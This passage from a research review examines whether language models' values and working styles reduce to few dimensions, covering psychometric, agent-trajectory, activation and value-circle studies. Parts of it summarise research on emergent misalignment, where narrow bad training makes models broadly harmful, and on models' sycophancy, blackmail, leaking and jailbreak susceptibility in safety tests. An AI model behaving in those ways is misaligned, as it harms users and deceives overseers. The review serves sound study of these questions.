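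Here $p_{xy}$ is the probability that the model prefers outcome x to outcome y, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of an outcome's utility, and $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. The formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

The formula places outcomes on a line, separately for each model, whereas a scaling places models on a line. Two models can each rank the 500 outcomes with perfect consistency and still disagree in many independent ways, so this result is not evidence that models' values are one-dimensional.

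Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models have utilities more similar to one another. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They suggest that overlapping training data is the cause.

Convergence makes the differences between models smaller, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of dimensions needed to describe them. Suppose each model's utilities are the sum of a shared part and an individual part of the same size, and the individual parts are unrelated to the shared part and to each other. Any two models then have a similarity of $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. Halving the individual parts raises the similarity to $1/(1+0.25) = 0.8$, but the models still differ in as many directions as before.

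In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated language models' utilities for 150 US policy proposals. They used Llama 3.3 70B to simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, then ran a PCA on these and the models together. The first component separated left from right, and most of the language models clustered together. The published plot shows two components because it is two-dimensional, so it isn't evidence that two are enough. The axes also depend partly on how Llama simulated the politicians and parties.

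### Questionnaires for people and for models

Models' answers to psychological questionnaires vary mostly along far fewer dimensions than the number of traits the questionnaires are meant to measure. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on personality, empathy, values, well-being and other subjects, all written for people. The first component explained 47.1% of the variance in scores, the second 12.0%, and the first five together 74.0%.

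These figures are based on one score per questionnaire. Plisiecki and colleagues first reduced each questionnaire to its main factor so that long questionnaires would not dominate the result. This also discarded any other dimensions within a questionnaire, so the individual answers probably have more structure than the 45 scores do.

The large component seems to reflect, in part, how readily a model claims inner experience. The researchers asked the models to answer again as a typical human and looked for items on which they then disagreed less. A score weighted towards these items correlated with the component at 0.864. Human ratings of 289 items also linked the component to socially desirable answers. Six rated properties together explained 22.1% of the variance in how strongly items related to the component. A model's scores for empathy, mindfulness and emotional control may therefore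 depend heavily on one response habit.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* takes up the possibility that human questionnaires simply ask about the wrong things. Its 300 items concern habits such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The factor analysis used the 240 items in which a model rates a statement about itself, and it produced five factors:

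- **Responsiveness:** adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- **Deference:** staying within the request and withholding judgment.
- **Guardedness:** caution and refusal of ambiguous requests.
- **Boldness:** original, confident and opinionated answers.
- **Verbosity:** disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

Parallel analysis, the planned method for choosing the number of factors, keeps only factors larger than those in random data of the same size. It suggested 19. A table of 25 models can have at most 24 dimensions, so 19 would hardly be a simplification. The study instead compared solutions with five to nine factors for fit, stability and ease of interpretation, and chose five. Five was the smallest number compared, so the result doesn't rule out four or fewer.

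The five factors explain 31.2% of the variance. They reappeared almost unchanged when the analysis used the other 15 runs of each model. This is strong evidence that the models describe themselves consistently, but both halves of the data contain the same 25 models. Most factors also remained in a harder test, which removed one developer's models at a time. The verbosity factor, however, changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. Its similarity to the original fell to 0.611, on a coefficient that is 1 for identical patterns.

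The factors mostly did not predict behavior. In the same study, 151 people rated a sample drawn from 2,500 open-ended responses by the same models. The models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with these ratings. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, and was −0.14 for guardedness, even though human raters and language-model judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded. When models chose between responses to a scenario instead of rating statements, their ranking on the same subjects was unrelated to the original one (an average correlation of −0.07). The five factors therefore describe how models rate statements about themselves, and a different kind of question could produce different factors.

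### Measuring how agents work

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses records of behaviour instead of questionnaires. It studies agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The data are 345,667 trajectories (step-by-step records of individual runs) from 21 public benchmarks, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

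The analysis used 27,803 of these trajectories. Zhao and colleagues removed incomplete or very short records, required every model to appear in at least two kinds of task, and took at most 30 trajectories for each combination of model, task and harness.

They described each trajectory with 318 features of two kinds. For the 211 functional features, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B labeled the actions in every step with categories such as planning, reasoning and executing. These features record how often and when each category occurs, which categories appear together, and which follow one another. The 107 linguistic features come from LIWC-22, a dictionary-based program that measures, for example, what share of an agent's words are pronouns or expressions of certainty.

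An agent may plan a lot because its task or harness demands it. The researchers therefore estimated these effects for each feature with the model

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{harness}} + \gamma_{\text{model}} + e_i$$

and subtracted the task and harness terms. Three filters then reduced the list of features:

| Filter | Requirement | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Two random halves of a model's runs on the same kind of task agree (reliability of at least 0.7) | 179 |
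| Cross-task consistency | Differences between models on one kind of task correlate with those on others (0.3 or more on average) | 118 |
| Discriminability | At least 10% of the remaining variation lies between models | 79 |

The 79 remaining features include 31 functional and 48 linguistic ones. Zhao and colleagues averaged each feature over each model's trajectories, ran a separate factor analysis for each kind of feature, and used parallel analysis to choose the number of factors. Two factors explained 78% of the variance in the functional features, and four explained 71% in the linguistic features.

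| Factor | Share of variance | Typical behavior at the high end | Examples of high-scoring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | 43% of functional | States a plan at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 |
| Deliberate | 35% of functional | Analyzes each result before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Talkative | 28% of linguistic | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models |
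| Responsible | 19% of linguistic | Uses "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o |
| Energetic | 17% of linguistic | Narrates its own checking in positive terms | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 |
| Absolutist | 7% of linguistic | Uses "not", "never", "all" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 |

### How solid are the six factors?

The two functional factors were very stable. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 12 times, leaving out a different kind of task each time, and always found two functional factors with nearly the same content. The number of linguistic factors varied from three to six and was four in only half of the repetitions. The absolutist factor was the least stable.

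Many of the functional features measure nearly the same thing, which makes the 78% figure less impressive. Of the 31 features retained, 20 record how often or when an agent plans or reasons. One is the share of actions that are planning, three give the amount of planning early, midway and late in the run, and others give the probability that planning follows some other action. An agent that plans at 80% of its steps, regardless of its previous action, will score high on nearly all of these. This overlap makes it almost inevitable that two factors will correspond to planning and reasoning.

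The labels are also uncertain. A human annotator labeled 56 steps from eight trajectories and agreed with GPT-OSS-120B only modestly, with a kappa of 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The high stability scores show that the automatic labels are consistent but don't rule out repeated mistakes.

The six factors are also not independent of one another. The researchers analyzed functional and linguistic features separately, so a functional factor could overlap with a linguistic one. In the published scores for 78 models, the deliberate and talkative factors correlate at 0.60, and the planful and responsible factors at −0.50. The first correlation falls to about 0.30 without six older models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek V2.5, Qwen 2.5 72B and three versions of Llama 3). A joint analysis of all 79 features might therefore keep fewer than six factors.

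Newer models tend to score lower on the responsible and energetic factors, which correlate with release date at −0.68 and −0.53 respectively. A sample of only recent models would probably vary less on these factors, and describing it might not require both.

### The gap between behavior and self-reported personality

Zhao and colleagues compared the six factors with the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The average correlation, ignoring signs, was 0.11, and no correlation was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Extraversion and the energetic factor should be related if their names describe similar traits, but they correlated at 0.07. Agreeableness and the responsible factor correlated at −0.20, when a positive correlation would be expected. In people,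 self-reported traits correlate with matching behavior at around 0.30.

The reported significance levels imply that roughly 64 models had both kinds of score. With that many models, unrelated scores would have an average absolute correlation of about 0.10 by chance, almost exactly the observed average. Individual pairs are harder to judge. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.07 runs from about −0.18 to 0.31, so it doesn't exclude a relationship as strong as the one in people. The overall pattern is still good evidence that personality questionnaire scores are a poor guide to how an agent works, especially since the 25-model study found a similar gap using questions written for models.

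### Values or working style?

The six factors describe working style much more than values. They show whether an agent announces its plans and how it phrases its notes. No feature records what an agent chooses when two goals conflict. The factor named "responsible" mainly measures cooperative and polite wording, and an agent could write "please" and "thanks" while ignoring its user's interests. Measuring values would require features such as whether an agent breaks a rule to finish a task, or whether it tells the user about a mistake.

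The filter for cross-task consistency could also remove such features. Suppose some models ask permission before deleting files but not before spending money, and others do the reverse. Each model behaves predictably, and the difference matters to users. But a feature that counts requests for permission would rank the models differently in the two kinds of task, so the filter would remove it. In total, 61 features passed the stability filter but failed this one.

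Even features that pass the filter can vary a good deal between tasks. At the threshold of 0.3, about 70% of the differences between models on one kind of task are noise or specific to that task. Averaging over all of a model's trajectories then hides most of this variation. The filter is reasonable, since without it the researchers might have mistaken the quirks of one benchmark for a general trait. They chose 0.3 because correlations in human personality research rarely exceed it. But the procedure can find only dimensions that hold across tasks, so it can't show how many more are needed to describe task-specific behavior.

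### Why the counts are not comparable

| Study | Respondents | Items | Dimensions | How the researchers set the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 28 models | 32 scores from 640 statements | 4 | Fixed in advance by theory |
| Ye and colleagues | 33 models × 21 instructions | 123 values | 5 | Scree plot, then reliability |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Models and simulated politicians | 150 policies | 2 plotted | Chosen for display |
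| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models | 45 questionnaire scores | 1 dominant | Size of the components |
| *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* | 25 models | 240 statements | 5 | Comparison of five to nine factors |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80 models | 79 features | 2 functional, 4 linguistic | Parallel analysis |

The two counts of five do not support each other, because their factors have little in common beyond some overlap between risk-taking and boldness. One count comes largely from models acting out assigned values, and the other from models describing their own habits.

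The percentages of variance are also hard to compare, because each is a share of a different total. The five factors in the 25-model study explain 31.2% of the variance in 240 items, equivalent to the variance of about 75 items. The final questionnaire keeps only the 100 items that fitted the factors best. If all of the explained variance belonged to those 100 items, the factors would explain 75% of their variance, close to the 78% that Zhao and colleagues report after discarding 180 of their 211 functional features. The true figure is lower, since the discarded items also account for some of the explained variance, but much of the gap between 31% and 78% could arise because the first percentage was calculated before poorly fitting items were removed and the second afterwards.

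The studies differ just as much in how they chose the number of factors. Zhao and colleagues followed parallel analysis and kept six factors in total. In the 25-model study, parallel analysis gave 19 factors, but five were kept.

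## Is the variation inside a single model low-dimensional?

Most of the dimension counts so far come from comparing different models. A single model's answers also vary with the role a prompt assigns, the language of the question and any further training. Researchers look for structure in this variation by studying both the model's answers and its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes internally for each piece of text.

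### A map of characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked how many dimensions describe the characters that one model can play. They applied the same procedure to three models:

1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and generated five prompts for each.
2. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asks for a view of people who take credit for others' work.
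3. Another language model judged whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all. Full and partial performances counted as separate roles, and the researchers dropped any with fewer than ten answers.
4. They averaged the activations at a middle layer of the model over all the remaining answers, which left one long list of numbers per role.
5. They subtracted the average across roles and ran a PCA on the result.

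They then repeated the analysis with 240 character traits, such as calm or flippant, in place of the roles.

| Model | Role averages | Components for 70% of variance, roles | Components for 70% of variance, traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

The researchers call this space fairly low-dimensional. That description fits Gemma better than Llama, which needs almost five times as many components even with fewer roles.

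Each model has its own internal coordinates, so their components are not directly comparable. The researchers measured how closely each role's average aligned with each component, then correlated these values between models. The three models largely share the first component, with correlations above 0.92 for every pair. Bards, ghosts and leviathans fall toward one end of it, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants fall toward the other. Agreement drops quickly after that. On the second component, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, but both correlate below 0.61 with Gemma. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.56, and Gemma's component is almost unrelated to theirs.

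The default character, the assistant that answers when no prompt assigns another role, is near one end of the first component. If each component's range across roles is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the assistant is 0.03 from the nearest end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end of each of the next nine. The Assistant Axis is the default character's average activation minus the average activation of the fully played roles. It is similar but not identical to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

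### The axis before instruction tuning

Two tests on base models suggest that the axis partly predates instruction tuning. In the first, the researchers fed the tuned Gemma's answers into its base version and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those from the tuned model. Some similarity was inevitable because both versions processed the same text. The result shows that the base model already distinguishes these characters in much the same way, though it doesn't show whether the base model would play them the same way.

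The second test added the axis from tuned models to the activations of base Gemma and base Llama 3.1 70B while these completed openings such as "My job is to". Pushing toward the assistant end made the models describe supportive and professional work, such as therapy or consulting, more often and a religious purpose less often. The assistant therefore seems to build on types of helpful people that the models had already learned from ordinary text.

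### Characters and their values

The map shows less about values than it might appear to, because averaging each role's answers to all 240 questions tends to cancel out differences tied to particular questions. If one character excuses theft and condemns lying, while another does the reverse, their averages could be close together even though their value profiles differ on both subjects.

In the study itself, for example, angels and demons are at a similar distance from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gives harmful answers more often. Across roles, position on the axis correlates with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

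The default character is also only one of the characters mapped, and the spread of the others doesn't show what the assistant would say about euthanasia or taxes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues leave profiles of preferences and values to future work. Researchers can't assume that a model expresses its default values through the same mechanism as assigned ones, because *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) identifies some neurons that are active in both cases and others that are specific to one.

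Even the main axis depends on the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) computed it for Qwen 3 32B in 30 languages other than English. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise is unlikely to explain the low figure for Swahili, since two independent runs in that language agreed at 0.886.

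### UniVaR and the case for many dimensions

Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, argue that short lists of dimensions are bound to miss much of a model's values. They note that well-known theories and surveys of human values use only 6, 10 or 19 dimensions. Their alternative, UniVaR, is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a piece of text. None of these numbers needs a meaning of its own.

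To build it, Cahyawijaya and colleagues collected 87 values from earlier research and generated 4,296 questions about them. After paraphrasing and translating the questions, they gathered about a million question-answer pairs for training. The study covers 15 models and 25 languages, but only 127 model-language pairs, because not every model supports every language. They treat each model-language pair as a separate source of values, so ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese count as two. They translated all answers back into English to remove the most obvious clue to the source.

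The network learns by comparing samples of answers. If $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the embeddings of two samples from source $i$, training minimizes

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z'_j)/\tau)}$$

where $B$ is the number of sources in a batch, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula penalizes mistakes. The loss is small when samples from the same source have similar embeddings and samples from different sources do not.

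The researchers then tested whether the UniVaR embedding of a new answer reveals its source. They identified the right one of the 127 sources 20.4% of the time by comparing the answer with its nearest neighbors, compared with 4.0% for the best ordinary text embedding and 0.8% for guessing. UniVaR's accuracy fell to a few percent on questions unrelated to values, such as requests for computer code, which suggests that it doesn't rely only on each model's general writing style. It could still rely on stylistic habits that appear only when a model discusses values.

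UniVaR's main advantage is that it can detect differences for which nobody has defined an axis. In one example, ChatGPT emphasizes freedom of choice about vaccination when it answers in English and social responsibility when it answers in Chinese. Answers in the same language from different models tend to cluster together, so the language can affect the embedding more than the model does. The disadvantage is that a user has to reread the answers to learn what a difference between two embeddings is about.

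The results don't show that values need many dimensions. Cahyawijaya and colleagues chose a high-dimensional format at the start, and telling sources apart doesn't necessarily require many dimensions. If the answers contained little noise, 127 sources could each have a different position on a single line. Showing that values need many dimensions would require comparing UniVaR with lower-dimensional versions and finding that these lose information about values.

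### Values within one session

Another way to look for structure is to test whether a model's answers within a single conversation fit together as a person's do. In the 19-value version of Schwartz's circle, people who value excitement also tend to value independence, which is nearby, and to care less about conformity, which is on the opposite side.

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a standard 57-item questionnaire on these values, with all the items in one session. They ran 300 sessions for each kind of prompt and computed how the 19 values correlated across sessions. They then placed the values on a plane, with strongly correlated values close together, and rotated it to match a map from 53,472 people as closely as possible. The table shows the remaining mismatch across models and randomness settings, where 0 is a perfect match.

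| Prompt | Mismatch with the human map |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42–0.92 |
| A name, such as a title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| A short character description written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| One value to emphasize | 0.10–0.23 |

With the questionnaire alone, the models did not reproduce the human pattern. Their answers varied little between sessions and were often inconsistent across items that measured the same value. In one setting, Gemma 2 27B's answers to some items never changed. Correlations require variation, so the researchers could not compute them at all, but this doesn't mean that the default character has no values.

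The human pattern appeared when the prompt told the model to answer as a person who emphasizes one value, such as protecting the natural environment. The model then scored that value highest, its neighbors on the circle somewhat lower and the opposite values lowest. For five of the six models, the average score followed a wave around the circle. If $\theta$ is the position of the value being scored and $\phi$ that of the emphasized value, such a wave has the form

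$$s(\theta,\phi) = a + b\cos(\theta-\phi) = a + b\,(\cos\phi\cos\theta + \sin\phi\sin\theta)$$

Only two numbers, $\cos\phi$ and $\sin\phi$, then determine the whole profile. To the extent that the models follow this curve, the profiles of their assigned characters vary in two dimensions, even though the questionnaire measures 19 values.

This is good evidence that models can fill in a plausible set of values from a single hint, which Rozen and colleagues interpret as an implicit understanding of how human values relate. But as in Ye and colleagues' study, the differences come largely from the assigned values, so the two dimensions don't carry over to the default character.

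### A single direction for good and bad

The boldest argument that a model's values are simple comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers have also found directions in the model's activations that increase or reduce this behavior. The argument is that if one direction controls good and bad conduct on every subject, the model must store morality as something close to a single number.

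*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers some support. Models can learn the narrow harmful task on its own, but the general solution is more stable and more efficient. We would expect this if training could use a general distinction between good and bad that the model already has.

The way researchers compute such a direction weakens the argument, however. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses 50 questions, each with a misaligned and an aligned answer, and averages the difference in activations:

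$$v = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\left(h_i^{\text{misaligned}} - h_i^{\text{aligned}}\right)$$

The difference between two averages is always a single direction, so this method would find only one even if the answers differed in many ways. According to the same study, that direction may also reflect the content or style of the answers.

The evidence would be more convincing if different kinds of bad training produced the same direction. Earlier work reported that the directions from different datasets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the similarity depends on the format of the data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for those from bad medical advice and insecure code. In Qwen 2.5 32B, training on the same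 medical advice rewritten as code produced a direction with a similarity of only 0.46 to the original.

They also removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing the model's own direction reduced the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. If the direction were fully shared, both removals should have reduced the rate. The reported comparison doesn't include removing a random direction, so some of the increase could be general damage to the model.

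These results also bear on the claim that narrow training gives a model a new character. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe emergent misalignment as a shift into a broadly coherent "evil" persona. Li, Dai and colleagues object that the harm is uneven, because questions get more harmful answers when their activations are closer to those of the training data (the average correlation between harmfulness and distance is −0.73). Models that they only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

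The training method also matters. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organization FAR.AI, varied the rank of the training update, which limits how many independent directions the update can use. Misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50 and fell at higher ranks. The spread of bad behavior may therefore reflect a constraint on training as well as the structure of the model's values.

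### Simple verdicts, complex reasons

Even a perfectly general good-bad direction would not make values simple, because it could record a verdict without containing the reasons for it. A court's verdict of guilty or not guilty takes one bit, while the law behind it fills many volumes. In symbols, suppose a model's judgment of a situation $q$ is

$$v(q) = w\cdot h(q)$$

where $h(q)$ is its activation and $w$ is the good-bad direction. The result is one number, but all the work of deciding which situations count as good goes into computing $h(q)$.

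Lu, Song and Wang (2025) provide a useful test of this reply in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave 175 statements about values to Qwen 2.5 14B and ran a PCA on its activations. At one layer, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision to support or oppose each statement. No other component correlated with the decision above 0.3, so a single direction does seem to encode the decision.

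But the same direction also tracks whether the model accepts simple facts. Scores along it correlated at 0.995 with scores along a direction computed from true and false statements about alphabetical order. Being able to express a model's agreement with any fact as one number doesn't make factual knowledge one-dimensional, and the same applies to values. The weaker claim that a few directions predict most moral judgments could still hold, but supporting it would require evidence from many separate judgments.

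A model can also be simple in how it varies and complex in what it values. Suppose its answer to question $q$ in role $r$ is

$$y_{rq} = f_q + a_r g_q$$

where $f_q$ is its default answer, $a_r$ is the strength of the role and $g_q$ is the role's effect on that question. PCA subtracts each question's average across roles, which removes $f_q$ and leaves exactly one dimension. If there are 100 questions and the default answers follow no pattern, however, it still takes 100 numbers to state what the default character thinks.

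Knowing $a_r$ can be enough for some purposes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues prevented Qwen's and Llama's activations from moving too far from the assistant end of their axis. On prompts that assign a harmful role, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on their tests of ability. It didn't require a list of the models' values. Predicting the default character's view on a new moral question would require $f_q$, which the axis doesn't provide.

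Models could also differ from each other along few dimensions while each one varies internally along many. If several models' default characters differed only in how cautious they were, one dimension would separate them, even if each model could play hundreds of characters that took 19 or more dimensions to describe.

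## What can make language models look simpler than they are?

A legislature looks simpler than it is when two distant blocs vote together, when researchers pool many small subjects, or when leaders keep divisive questions off the floor. Similar conditions can arise in sets of language models. Models also differ enormously in ability, and questionnaire items often repeat one another's wording, neither of which has a close parallel in Congress. Researchers have measured some of these effects in language models but so far have only inferred others from legislatures.

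### Blocs of models

In the simulated Senates, a wide gap between the parties on a few subjects hid a dozen or more other dimensions. The same arithmetic applies to any respondents, so two groups of models that were far apart would also hide other dimensions. Researchers need to measure whether real sets of models contain such groups.

Mixing base and instruction-tuned models is the most obvious way a sample could make language models look simpler than they are. In all three pairs that Aldahoul and colleagues compared, the tuned model was to the left of the base model. In their 2022 scores, the gap between the base and tuned groups accounts for roughly three quarters of the variance among the six models. A researcher who scaled such a sample might name the main axis "liberal to conservative", although it would mostly separate tuned models from untuned ones.

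The gap between untuned and tuned models might not lie along a single line if more model families were compared. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed 106 models and about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey in a space of ten values from Schwartz's theory. Tuning moved every family they compared, but in different directions. Qwen moved almost straight toward the human average, while early Llama models moved in a quite different direction. Studies of values mostly test tuned models anyway, so this gap is largely absent from their data.

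Models could also form blocs by developer, but the evidence suggests these are much weaker than political parties. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models generalize deep values or shallow preferences, compared the answers of every pair of models. Pairs from the same developer agreed on 76.8% of questions, and other pairs on 72.2%. A regression that allowed for differences between individual models put the gap at 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 6.8. By comparison, if legislators each follow their party 95% of the time, two from the same party agree on about 90% of votes, while two from opposing parties agree on about 10% of the votes that divide the parties.

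How strongly models group by developer also depends on the subject. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) counted the values that models expressed in scenarios where they disagreed strongly. Models from the same developer generally had similar priorities. All the Claude models, for example, gave consistent weight to ethical responsibility. But three of the nine value categories shown, including social equity and justice, had no clear pattern by developer. The study suggests that developers' written guidelines and training cover these areas less consistently. If so, the guidelines would align a developer's models only on the subjects they cover, but the study didn't test this explanation.

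Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, found a similar split between subjects. Eighteen models from six developers completed short scenarios by choosing among five options that ran from one end of a scale to the other. On 14 of the scales, one end was a defect, such as flattery or overconfidence. Bosnjakovic ranked five developers on each scale and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's $W$, which was 0.527. For $m$ rankings, the average correlation between any two of them is

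$$\bar r = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

which gives 0.49 for the 14 scales. On three scales that measured outlook and had no correct end, $W$ was 0.289 and the average correlation was −0.07.

The 14 scales overlap, since five measure forms of sycophancy and two measure false balance in opposite directions. Without the sycophancy scales and the duplicate false-balance scale, the average correlation is still 0.38. Developers therefore seem to differ consistently in how many defects their models show, but this study provides no evidence that they differ along a single dimension of political or social outlook.

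Meta came last on most of the defect scales largely because of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Without it, Meta moves from fifth to third on two scales. Part of the apparent grouping of models by developer may therefore reflect a difference in ability.

### Capability and release date

In tests of ability, a single factor can strongly dominate the data on language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found one factor that explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across 156 models, and parallel analysis kept no others. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor explains at least 58% of the variance in each.

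Newer models tend to do better at everything, which produces part of this pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of five benchmarks across 19 models. Removing the time trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, so release date inflates the common factor but doesn't account for all of it. Model size is another likely source. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is often a stand-in for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

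Testing old and new models together can also make them look simpler than they are, because a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will rank in the same order on almost any test. Epoch AI, a research group, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

A dominant capability factor can also obscure differences between developers' models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, general capability accounted for about half of the variance in benchmark scores. The second component mainly separated Claude models from OpenAI's, and it was only borderline significant under parallel analysis.

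None of these benchmarks measures values, but capability could leak into value items through comprehension. Suppose that all models have identical values and would give the answer $v_j$ to item $j$ if they understood it. Model $i$ understands any given item with probability $u_i$, and otherwise gives a default answer $d_j$, such as "agree". Its average answer is then

$$y_{ij} = u_i v_j + (1-u_i)d_j = d_j + u_i(v_j-d_j)$$

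This is a perfect one-dimensional pattern, with comprehension as the position and $v_j - d_j$ as the loading. A researcher would find one strong dimension even though the models' values don't differ at all. Refusals can produce the same pattern if $u_i$ is the probability that a model answers and $d_j$ is the score the researcher gives to a refusal, often the midpoint of the scale.

The formula shows that a leak is possible, but not how large it is in practice. Most current models can understand a survey question, so comprehension probably matters most when a sample includes very small or old models, while refusal could matter at any level of ability.

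The closest measurements come from safety tests. *Safetywashing* (2024) introduced a check that scores models on the first principal component of capability benchmarks and correlates this score with a safety benchmark. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) made similar comparisons using two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. In R-Judge, one of its safety benchmarks, models judge whether records of other agents' actions are unsafe.

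| What the researchers scored | Rank correlation with knowledge | Models |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records | 0.71 | 20 |
| R-Judge, accuracy on safe records only | 0.16 | 20 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | 21 |
| The same scenarios, larger set of models | −0.16 | 40 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | 0.08 | 21 |
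| The same attempts, larger set of models | 0.34 | 41 |

The R-Judge rows use MMLU alone, and the others combine the two tests. The scoring rule determines whether the same models' answers to the same R-Judge records are strongly or barely related to knowledge. The changes between the smaller and larger sets could be due to chance.

Scoring can also make weak models look good. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest of 18 models on GPQA, had the best AgentHarm score. But Mistral Nemo, which was even weaker, had one of the worst, so being weak doesn't guarantee a good score.

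These safety scores did not reduce to a single capability dimension. Parallel analysis of five scores for each of 18 models kept no factors, although Wang and colleagues consider that sample too small to establish any structure. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. These results show that capability can affect measures of behavior, but not that it is the main influence on answers to questionnaires about values.

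Release date is also related to some value-like behavior. Bosnjakovic found that newer models from four developers were less sycophantic than their predecessors, and two of the six factors in Zhao and colleagues' study of agents correlated with release date. A sample covering several years could therefore contain an axis from older to newer models, which a researcher might mistake for a difference in values between models of the same period.

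### Similar wording

Some apparent structure in value profiles may come from the questions. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the human value structure they could find without collecting any answers. They used the same type of 57-item questionnaire as Rozen and colleagues, with three items for each of 19 values.

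The researchers computed an embedding of each item's text. The raw embeddings all looked alike because the items share so much phrasing, so the researchers subtracted the questionnaire's average embedding from each one. They then calculated the similarity between all 171 pairs of values and compared the results with correlations from people in 49 countries.

Similarity of wording correlated at 0.74 with the human correlations, explaining 55% of their variance. When the researchers plotted the values on a plane, the embeddings produced a circle much like the human one. When random numbers replaced the embeddings, even the three items for each value did not group together.

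A simple model shows how this could affect a count. Suppose that respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the item's embedding $e_j$, with weights $a_i$ that are random, unrelated to each other and equal in variance. Then

$$y_{ij} = a_i\cdot e_j \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{Cov}(y_j,y_k) = \sigma^2\, e_j\cdot e_k$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weights. Two items correlate exactly as much as their embeddings resemble each other. Respondents with no organized set of values would therefore reproduce much of the human circle, provided that they answered similar sentences in similar ways.

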